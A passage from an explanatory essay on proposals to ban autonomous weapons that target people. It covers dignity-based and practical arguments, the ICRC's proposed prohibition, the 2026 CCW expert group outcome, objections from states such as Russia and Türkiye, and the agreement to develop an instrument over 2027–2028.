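Sparrow's argument about contempt could support a ban on targeting people with machines if enemies came to share the convention he describes. A treaty might help create that convention. If most states declared that hunting people with machines is degrading, an army that later did it would know that the other side would see it that way. The martial contract would support a ban only on sophisticated weapons, which would not cover the commander's simple missile.

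Someone who thinks that dignity adds nothing to the argument may still want strict limits beyond existing law, or a ban, because the weapons make mistakes or spread to criminals. People who judge weapons by their behaviour may also want some prohibitions. Haiden, for example, suggests banning weapons that cannot respond to a surrender.

All four rules allow the approved-list version because it involves no autonomous weapon. This is a serious gap for anyone who thinks the officer's 20-second approval was no better than the missile. Human Rights Watch has a partial answer. It wants the treaty to begin with a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, which would apply to what people do rather than to a type of system. This duty could cover an officer who approves whatever the software proposes, though a court would have to decide how much thought "meaningful" control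 requires.

### The people inside the tank

The ICRC has proposed the most exact wording for a ban on targeting people. In August 2026 it asked states to prohibit weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile otherwise represents one or more people. The quoted words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. This deals with the awkward case of landmines, since the new rule would treat a missile that searches for soldiers much as most states already treat anti-personnel mines.

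The ICRC would let armies use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. These do not switch between military and civilian use as other objects can. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus is a lawful target only while the army is using it, so a weapon sent to find it might arrive too late.

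Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could not target soldiers walking across a field, but it could target a tank and kill the crew inside. The ICRC can defend this difference because its main reasons are practical. The weapon is much less likely to confuse a tank with something civilian than to mistake a farmer for a soldier, or a wounded soldier for one who can still fight. The ICRC also fears that armed groups and police forces would acquire weapons designed to hunt people. Its paper refers to ethical concerns once and never uses the word "dignity".

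A rule that bans autonomous weapons from targeting people but lets them target crewed vehicles is harder to justify on grounds of dignity. If the wrong is that nobody was aware of the particular people who died, as Koch argues, the tank crew have the same complaint as the men on foot. A supporter of the rule could reply that the wrong lies in reducing people to data points, which the weapon that hit the tank didn't do because it had only a profile of a vehicle. But it killed the crew without representing them at all, and it is hard to see why they should find that more respectful. To be consistent, a supporter who appeals to dignity would have to extend the ban to vehicles with people inside, which armies would resist much more.

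In 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before armies had widely adopted them. The ban is a protocol to the same convention under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons. This shows that a treaty need not wait for a disaster and can protect people whom it is lawful to kill. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the lasers cause a distinct injury, permanent blindness, whereas a missile does its targets the same physical harm whether a person or an AI selects them.

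### What the experts agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The United Nations General Assembly, which votes by majority, has moved faster. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Five months later, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC repeated their call for a treaty against the weapons, which they described as "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant".

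A state can support such a resolution without finding the weapons repugnant. In the preamble to resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly worries that the weapons will spread and make conflicts more likely, but also recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

The convention's expert group finished its work on the night of 4 September 2026, when it agreed on "elements of an instrument", which are material for a possible future agreement whose legal form states have yet to choose. Its chair summarised them the following week, in a session labelled in an automatic transcript as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In that summary he listed a description of the weapons, the rules of humanitarian law that apply to them, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility,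 but he did not mention ethics or dignity.

The final version cuts an earlier draft's reference to ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version also drops the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable and explainable, and it covers only international humanitarian law, while the draft covered all international law. In the same transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

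The narrower scope matters for dignity because the agreed elements now leave out human rights law, which limits what police may do and, in some treaties, explicitly protects dignity. The elements, as the chair summarised them, also treat human control as a means of complying with the law, so they give an army no reason to keep a human involved for the sake of the person killed.

### The states that object

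Russia told the other delegations in September that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and it said the weapons had big advantages that could reduce the harm war does. It believed each state should decide for itself how to keep its weapons under human control.

According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded its own interpretation. It said that the elements create no new obligations, that references to human judgement do not require someone to control a weapon directly at every moment, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. It also wanted to protect military research and industry, and to avoid having to share source code or training data.

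The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Washington asked for flexibility over how people exercise their judgement, and could use Wood's account of control in advance as a respectable argument for it. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

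Some of these points are fair. Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons and, as Wood points out, requiring human control of every attack would rule out missile defences. Russia's claim about reducing harm is Arkin's argument without his caution or the moratorium he supported, and Russia gave no evidence for it in that statement. None of these points answers the objection that killing by machine violates dignity even when it is lawful. Russia and Türkiye had little need to answer it because they were discussing a text based on humanitarian law.

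### Two more years

In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to an ICRC statement reported by Anews. Support was also growing inside the convention, where by September 70 members wanted to start negotiating a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch counts this as a majority, but the convention's rules require consensus.

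The members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the others settled for "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and will then recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty at once and repeated its call to prohibit weapons that target people.

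Supporters of binding rules include the UN Secretary-General, the Pope and the Red Cross, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. They can support such rules for different reasons. The Vatican has appealed to human dignity and the need for human judgement. Before the conference, the UN human rights office raised questions about accountability, about whether machines can make the assessments the law requires, and about criminals getting hold of the weapons, according to Anews.

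If the convention cannot produce a treaty, supporters of one may pursue it elsewhere, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly. Rosert and Sauer foresaw such a move in 2019 and thought that dignity would carry more weight there than in a forum devoted to the laws of war. A treaty negotiated in the Assembly could cover police forces as well as armies, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.
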